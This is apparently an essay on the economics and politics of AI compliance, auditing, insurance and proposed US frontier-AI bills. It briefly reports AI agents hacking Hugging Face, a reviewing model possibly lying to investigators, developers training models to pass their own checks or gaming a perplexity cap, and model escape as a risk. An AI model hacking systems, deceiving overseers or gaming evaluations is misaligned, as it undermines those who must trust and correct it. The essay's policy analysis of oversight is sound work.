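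So far most of the money has gone to firms' own staff. The US government counted 418,000 compliance officers in 2024 and expected about 3% more by 2034, Tech Monitor reports. Software companies would like part of that wage bill. Steve Morgan of Pegasystems, which sells software to banks, described his company's project at Santander in Brazil, in which generative AI extracted data from legal documents of up to 200 pages. He said it cut staffing by 80% and raised accuracy by 5%, to 98%. But he warned that general-purpose models aren't accurate or predictable enough for a bank's compliance experts.

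Companies that sell compliance software would earn little from laws on frontier AI. If ten developers each paid $100,000 a year for a compliance program, the whole market would be worth $1 million a year. The companies would earn much more from rules that apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, such as Europe's rules on high-risk systems.

Consultants and lawyers have more to lose, because they often charge by the hour. A law firm that bills 100 hours at $500 earns $50,000. If AI cuts the job to 20 hours, the firm earns only $10,000 at the same rate. If it could charge a fixed fee of $30,000 instead, the client would save $20,000 and the firm would earn three times as much per hour, but only until another firm offered the same work for less.

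Some consultancies sell the automation. In *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value*, Deloitte urges frontier developers to automate their compliance with California's and New York's laws, and warns of fines of up to $30 million per violation. That figure matches an earlier version of New York's bill, but is ten times the maximum in the amended law. Consultants gain when clients fear a rule, so their estimates of penalties deserve as much suspicion as an industry's estimates of what the rule will cost.

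### Evaluators and auditors

Evaluators test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Auditors check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan. The same organisation may do both.

Until recently no American law made a frontier developer hire an auditor. California's legislators took audit requirements out of SB 53 and three other AI bills, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The analysis quotes a letter in which business groups opposing another bill called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The lack of a requirement may have kept people from becoming auditors, which left few auditors to lobby for a requirement.

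Illinois has created customers for AI auditors through SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The federal government is also creating customers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

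#### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor with only a few possible customers can't easily afford to offend one. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, writing it would cost the auditor $2 million on average. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, lets officially designated auditors accept fees from the companies they assess but forbids any payment that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). A dissatisfied developer can still hire another auditor the following year.

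Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money for them, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. With a common pool, each developer would pay in no matter which evaluator it got, so it couldn't save money by dropping one. Somebody would still have to assign the evaluators, and developers would want a say in that.

Donations can also keep a safety organization from depending on AI companies' money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and investigates incidents, is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. But it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models.

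#### The investigation that OpenAI paid for in tokens

METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the activity of about 1,200 agents and the more than 70,000 messages they exchanged.

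That comes to about $330 per agent. A person reading one message a minute would have needed almost 1,200 hours for the messages, or about $175,000 at $150 an hour, and would still have had to read the agents' other work. Using AI therefore saved a great deal of time, but may not have saved much money. It also changed who supplied the labour, because most of the resources came from the company under investigation, whereas most of the money in an investigation by people goes to investigators.

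A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR deserves credit for his candour, and a firm that needed OpenAI's business next year would have had more reason to keep quiet. In Albergotti (2026), *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, a Semafor editor cites the $400,000 bill as a sign that oversight may be too expensive. But that is a tiny sum for a frontier developer. It is a large one for a nonprofit, which is why the free credits matter.

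### Private bodies with an official role

Several proposals would make private checkers part of the regulatory system. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let standards slip.

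Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which a developer that opted in and met a private body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. He also wanted several of these bodies to compete.

Competition is a danger in both schemes because companies will prefer the cheapest and least demanding regulator whose certificate is valid. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they work only if officials can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. Automated checks make that harder, because a very cheap audit is no longer a sign of a careless one. They also make it easier, since officials could run several regulators' tools on the same model and compare the results.

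Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, has promoted the idea in the states. It sponsored SB 813, an earlier version of which would have protected certified companies from some liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The version that became law dropped that protection. A court may consider that a company passed an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The law also states that nobody has to hire a verification organisation to develop or sell AI. Developers therefore have much less reason to buy a certificate than under Ball's plan.

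A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone not on it may not carry out audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois goes further than California, and the other states have so far done less:

| State | What the measure does | Must developers hire a checker? | Status |
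|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Annual outside audits of large frontier developers | Yes | Law |
| California (SB 813) | Criteria for designating verification organisations by January 2028 | No | Law |
| California (AB 1405) | Register of AI auditors by January 2029 | No | Law |
| Virginia (SB 384 and HB 797) | Study of verification organisations | No | Law |
| Connecticut (HB 5222) | Voluntary pilot programme | No | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
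| Ohio (HB 628) | Licences for verification organisations | Not stated in the bill's title | Introduced |
| Minnesota | Licences for verification organisations | Not stated in the bill's title | Introduced |

The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Illinois and Virginia measures as enacted, and Fathom reported the Connecticut vote in an announcement.

#### Supporters and opponents

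Some auditors have backed these laws. BABL AI, an auditing firm, supported AB 1405 soon after its introduction (Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*), and Eticas, which also audits AI systems, supported SB 813. Their support fits Stigler's work on when American states began licensing occupations. A register reassures customers, but it also keeps out competitors who can't qualify. Accountants also stood to gain. In July the committee agreed to replace the accountancy board's president on a planned safety commission with a practising accountant who had AI auditing experience, though legislators later dropped the commission.

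Fathom is a different kind of supporter. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, so it doesn't stand to earn fees from the system it promotes.

Most of the opposition came from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law gives the work to an existing state agency and makes it consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that states would adopt incompatible standards, and the Business Software Alliance made a similar objection.

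OpenAI supported both California laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would still prefer a federal requirement, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and for access to sensitive information. A developer that expects audits anyway has reason to prefer one national set of auditors to a different set in each state.

Groups campaigning for stricter rules, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to make audits compulsory and independent (ARI 2026). They also want the government, not the companies, to set the standards.

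### When developers sell the compliance tools

Frontier developers may sell the AI that does the compliance work. Deloitte suggests that they turn their internal compliance systems into products. Other companies could also sell compliance tools that run on the developers' models, so the developers would earn something from most automated compliance even if they sold no compliance products themselves.

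Compliance tools would be a small business for frontier developers. If 50,000 firms each paid $200 a year, the $10 million would cover about two hours of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to support a costly rule on its own models for the sake of this income, though the income might make it a little more favorable to rules on everybody else's use of AI.

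The conflict of interest is more serious when the customer is a rival or a regulator. A developer that tests an unreleased model on a rival's system may reveal to the rival what the model can do. A regulator that uses a developer's model to check that same developer has the same problem as METR, but its findings can lead to legal penalties. The seller also knows best how its tool works, and could train its own models to pass its checks.

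Reformers have proposed several remedies, and each leaves something unsolved:

- Governments could approve several vendors. That limits what any one of them can charge, but tools built on the same underlying model may still make the same mistakes.
- Developers of tools could publish them. Container Solutions, a consultancy, has released an open-source system that gathers a company's compliance records in one place. Anyone can inspect an open tool, including a developer looking for ways to fool it.
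- Governments could do the testing. In June the European Union set up a panel of 60 independent experts who can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to investigate. The panel doesn't settle who pays for the computing that an investigation needs.
- The law could keep the roles apart. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that different organisations should build a model, test it and set the standard.

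The last remedy would have to cover the testing software as well as the tester. METR was separate from OpenAI but still depended on OpenAI's model. An evaluator could avoid this by using another company's model, but the developer under investigation would then have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records. Running that system on the evaluator's own computers would solve the problem, if the competitor agreed to share its weights.

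### Does automation make suppliers stronger or weaker?

Cheap software can reach every firm a rule covers, but it leaves suppliers with less money to spend on politics. Suppose 50,000 firms each pay a consultant $10,000 a year for help complying with a rule. The consultants take in $500 million and, at a 10% margin, make $50 million in profit. If software then does the job for $200 a firm, its sellers take in $10 million and, at a 50% margin, make $5 million. Suppliers as a group would then lose a tenth as much profit if the rule were repealed.

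The software companies may still lobby more than the consultancies. If 1,000 consultancies share the $50 million equally, each has $50,000 at stake, and none would pay for a $1 million campaign to save the rule. If two software companies share the $5 million equally, each has $2.5 million a year at stake, and either would pay for the whole campaign. Olson's theory of groups predicts that a small group with less to gain can be better organised than a large group with more. Consultancies can partly make up for this by lobbying through professional bodies they already belong to for other reasons, as accountants do.

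Companies that profit from selling compliance tools have a financial reason to defend the rules those tools serve. They would lose that reason if competition or a free tool removed the profit.

Suppliers can also respond to low prices by asking for rules that require more work. If a law requires one audit a year and the price of an audit falls tenfold, auditors' income from those audits also falls tenfold. Requiring monthly audits would restore it. That might be a good idea for models that change every few weeks, but auditors would have a financial reason to recommend it even if it weren't.

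### Are insurers better allies of safety?

An auditor earns a fee for a check whether or not it prevents any harm, but an insurer gains only if the check reduces claims by more than it costs. This is why car insurers pushed for airbags. Some insurers now exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, while others sell AI policies to customers that meet a safety standard.

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost its insurer $2 million, and a $20,000 check cuts that chance to 3%. The check would save the insurer an average of $40,000 a year in claims, so the insurer would come out ahead even if it paid for the check. If the check did nothing, the insurer would want to drop it, but the auditor would keep recommending it. For ordinary losses, insurers are better allies of safety than auditors because they have a reason to find out which checks work.

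Insurers have much less reason to push for protection against catastrophes, because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose that a $1 million audit halves a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The public's expected loss falls by $50 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million saves only $500,000, which is less than the audit costs, so it has no reason to insist on it.

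Insurers can also leave the market. Ball describes how, by the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits had caused a panic in the American insurance market. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment found insurance unaffordable or couldn't get it at all, and Congress created a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. An insurer that excludes AI losses saves money whether or not AI becomes safer. Its customers then have to cover those losses themselves, which gives them a reason to demand safer products, but a small company may be unable to pay victims.

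Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Evaluators can test a model before anything goes wrong, so an evaluator that doesn't depend on the developer for fees or computing is a more useful ally against the worst risks. Today, such evaluators rely on donors or the government.

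## How would cheaper compliance change support for the AI laws now proposed?

California's and New York's laws mostly require developers to do paperwork, which AI can increasingly do for them. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two would also make developers wait before releasing models or limit what they can build, and AI does much less to reduce the cost of complying with those rules.

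### The three bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, and industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte introduced a narrower version in July as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors.

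The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out the July bill's tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the regulator about serious incidents. A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess the company continuously. If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

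The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards, Hashim and colleagues report. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, based on assessments by independent verification organisations. An executive order already created a similar but voluntary review before release. In August, Schiff and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand,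 *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body for AI testing, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing and other inputs they use. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the power to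 halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

Safety campaigners have praised several of these efforts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the July FRONTIER bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases. But the campaign groups that wrote to the Senate in September, including ARI, asked for binding standards set by the government and for states to be free to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act meets only the second request, while the SAFE draft meets both. Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, wants national rules that override state laws, which none of the bills now offers.

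None of the three bills is law. Unenacted bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Four kinds of cost

The bills impose four kinds of costs. The entries for the FRONTIER Act follow the July text except where the summary of the revision shows a change.

| | Paperwork | Changes to the model or its security | Delay | Capability given up |
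|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER** | Frameworks, reports, audits | Mostly the developer's choice, with outside assessment | Only after an emergency order | Only what an order blocks |
| **MONITOR** | The application and its evidence | Whatever approval requires | Before every covered release | Models that fail to win approval |
| **SAFE AI** | Reports, and records for the evaluators | Enough to meet federal standards | Testing before internal use and before release | Possible limits on growth and on automated research |

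Call the paperwork *P*, the changes *S* and the capability given up *K*. If a model would earn *π* a month and the law delays it by *m* months, the total cost is *P* + *S* + *mπ* + *K*. A tool that removes a share *a* of the paperwork saves this fraction of the total:

*aP* / (*P* + *S* + *mπ* + *K*)

A hypothetical developer expects $2 billion a month from a new model and spends $5 million on the filing. A one-month delay could cost it up to $2 billion, in which case a tool that did the whole filing for free would save about 0.25% of the total. The loss may be smaller, because some customers will keep paying for the older model and others will buy the new one later.

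Suppose a law requires the same $5 million filing but lets the developer release the model immediately. If AI does 80% of the work at 1% of the old cost, as in the earlier example, the filing's cost falls to about $1.04 million, a saving of 79%.

AI can still shorten the delay if it speeds up the review itself. Cutting one week from the wait would be worth up to about $470 million to this developer, nearly a hundred times the cost of the filing. But the reviewers decide whether to trust the tools. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The developer would earn that much from the new model in a day and a half, so, like the drug makers that agreed to user fees, it has a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

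Reviewers also need tests they can run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The bills in Congress depend on similar evaluations. AI can run a test cheaply once somebody has designed it, but until those tests exist, a shorter review may just be less careful.

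Better AI makes the paperwork cheaper, but it could make one part of the SAFE draft more expensive, the rule that keeps people in charge of research. If unsupervised AI researchers would let the developer in the example release its next model three months sooner, the rule costs the developer up to $6 billion, and that cost rises as the AI researchers improve.

### Who would change sides?

#### The FRONTIER Act

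Cheaper compliance should matter most here, because most of the routine cost is paperwork and audits. Small developers' opposition should fade, although the July tiers already exempt them from the frameworks and audits. Large developers' support should weaken slightly as their smaller rivals' costs fall, but so little money is at stake that concern for their reputation could easily strengthen it instead.

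Licensed verifiers would probably become the bill's most reliable defenders, because the law would guarantee them customers and licences would limit their competition. The regulator would receive more reports and would want software to read them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, criticises the July bill for saying so little about the agency that would have to do this work.

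The prediction would be wrong if audit fees and compliance hours fell by, say, three-quarters and small developers still opposed the bill just as strongly. That would suggest they fear what the law might become, as the investors funding campaigns against it seem to.

#### The MONITOR Act

Cheaper paperwork should change almost nobody's mind about a licence. Large developers' views should depend on how long the review takes and how much time it adds to the voluntary one. If the voluntary review already takes three weeks and a licence takes four, the law costs the developer in the example one week's sales rather than four. A fixed timetable would also help with planning the launch, so a large developer could prefer a predictable licence to the reviews that senators complained about.

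A small developer covered by the law would suffer more from the wait. If it had $60 million in the bank, spent $20 million a month and had no older model to sell, it would run out of money after three months, however cheap the application was. Verifiers would support the act more strongly than they support FRONTIER, since no covered model could go on sale without an assessment. The regulator would have the same reasons for caution as the FDA.

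Anthropic's draft bill suggests that developers care a great deal about delay. The company had publicly asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the draft, which Politico obtained in October, would allow this only when a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls a catastrophe. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that the draft arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft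 after safety advocates objected. Such narrow conditions save Anthropic money, but a company that sincerely feared political interference in releases might write them too.

If developers that opposed MONITOR came to support it once AI could write the application, even though reviews took as long as before, delay would not have been their main objection.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Leading developers will probably oppose this draft more as AI improves, because they would lose more from limits on growth and on automated research. Which developers lose most depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on a capability measure and gain 10 points a year, while a follower's score 80 and gain 20. Without a rule, the follower catches up in two years. If the law allows everyone 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20. A cap on computing would restrict the biggest spender first. The draft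 allows both kinds of limit, so leaders have reason to prefer a limit on growth, and followers a limit on inputs such as computing. If they lobbied the other way, this account of their motives would be wrong.

Private evaluators have less to gain from the SAFE draft than from the other two, because government staff would do the testing. They will probably argue for outside organisations to have a larger role. If auditors campaigned for the draft as written, that would count against the prediction. CAISI would gain staff and authority, and would have the most to lose if a later Congress repealed the law.

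Small developers might welcome limits that bind only their larger competitors. They would fear the liability rules more than the required reports, since one large judgment could bankrupt them. If AI made the reports nearly free and small developers dropped their opposition while the liability rules stayed the same, that would be evidence that they had cared more about paperwork than liability.

### Why rivals may accept a costly rule that binds them all

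On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

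A company can want such a limit and still refuse to adopt it alone. The table gives an invented case with two developers. Each figure is a developer's yearly profit in billions of dollars, minus its expected losses from accidents.

| | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps to the limit** | 10 | 4 |
| **Developer ignores the limit** | 13 | 6 |

Each developer earns more by ignoring the limit, whatever its rival does. Both therefore ignore it and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both kept to it. A rule that binds both is worth $4 billion a year to each. Both would gain even if the rule burdened them equally, whereas firms usually support a costly rule because it burdens their rivals more.

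The bargain fails if a third developer, perhaps abroad, is free to take their customers. If that competition cut the profit of each company under the rule from $10 billion to $5 billion, both would do better without the rule. The bargain also fails if cheating is profitable. In the table, a company that cheats gains $3 billion a year, so if it has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $6 billion to deter it. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion a year for a single continuing violation. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations might deter executives more than the fines.

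Competitors also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree privately to hold back their products, which gives them a reason to prefer a statute. Schiff writes that he is glad the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", and he wants independent monitors inside every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The companies would also have to agree on how to measure capability. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested. It measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model predicts the next piece of text as well as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

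Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and train it by reward to write software or run experiments, making it more capable without breaking the rule. It could also worsen its score by leaving text like the test's out of the training data.

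Kaplan's company has an interest in this argument, because any single yardstick will suit some developers' methods better than others'. But his objection resembles the problem with the 10²⁶ threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would have made that problem harder to fix, because it would have let the regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them.

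### Which firm in the supply chain should a rule bind?

Frontier developers sell models to other companies, which adapt them for hospitals, banks or schools. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model of this relationship. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist that adapts its model, or both. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add.

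A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose each firm earns $10,000 for every point of safety in the finished product, and adding *x* points costs a firm $100 × *x*². Each firm adds 50 points, because one more would cost slightly more than it would earn.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
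|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Specialist's product must reach 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer must reach 60, specialist's product 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 | $840,000 | $840,000 |

When the rule binds only the specialist, the developer can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must bring the product's safety up to 90 anyway. Safety falls by 10 points, and the specialist loses most of its profit. When the rule binds both firms, safety rises and both earn more. Each firm would like the other to invest more, and the rule makes both do so. Without it, neither would keep a promise to invest more, because each pays the whole cost of its own investment and gets only half of the revenue.

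Even if compliance were cheaper, a safety minimum could still make a product less safe. If automation halved the specialist's cost of adding safety, the product would reach 150 points without a rule, and a minimum anywhere between 125 and 150 that applied only to the specialist would lower the product's safety.

All three bills put their main duties on frontier developers, so they avoid this mistake for the models they cover. But the July FRONTIER bill, which left states free to regulate the companies that deploy AI, would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a state set a weak standard for a hospital that uses such a model, and none for the model's developer, the developer could cut its safety work and leave the hospital to make up the difference.

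Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring effect in a wide range of settings, but only where the developer would invest in safety without a rule and the specialist makes a profit. Hospitals will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so developers have a reason to invest in that kind of safety without a rule. Few customers will pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, so developers have less of that safety work to cut, and a rule that binds only their customers would do little to make them do more.
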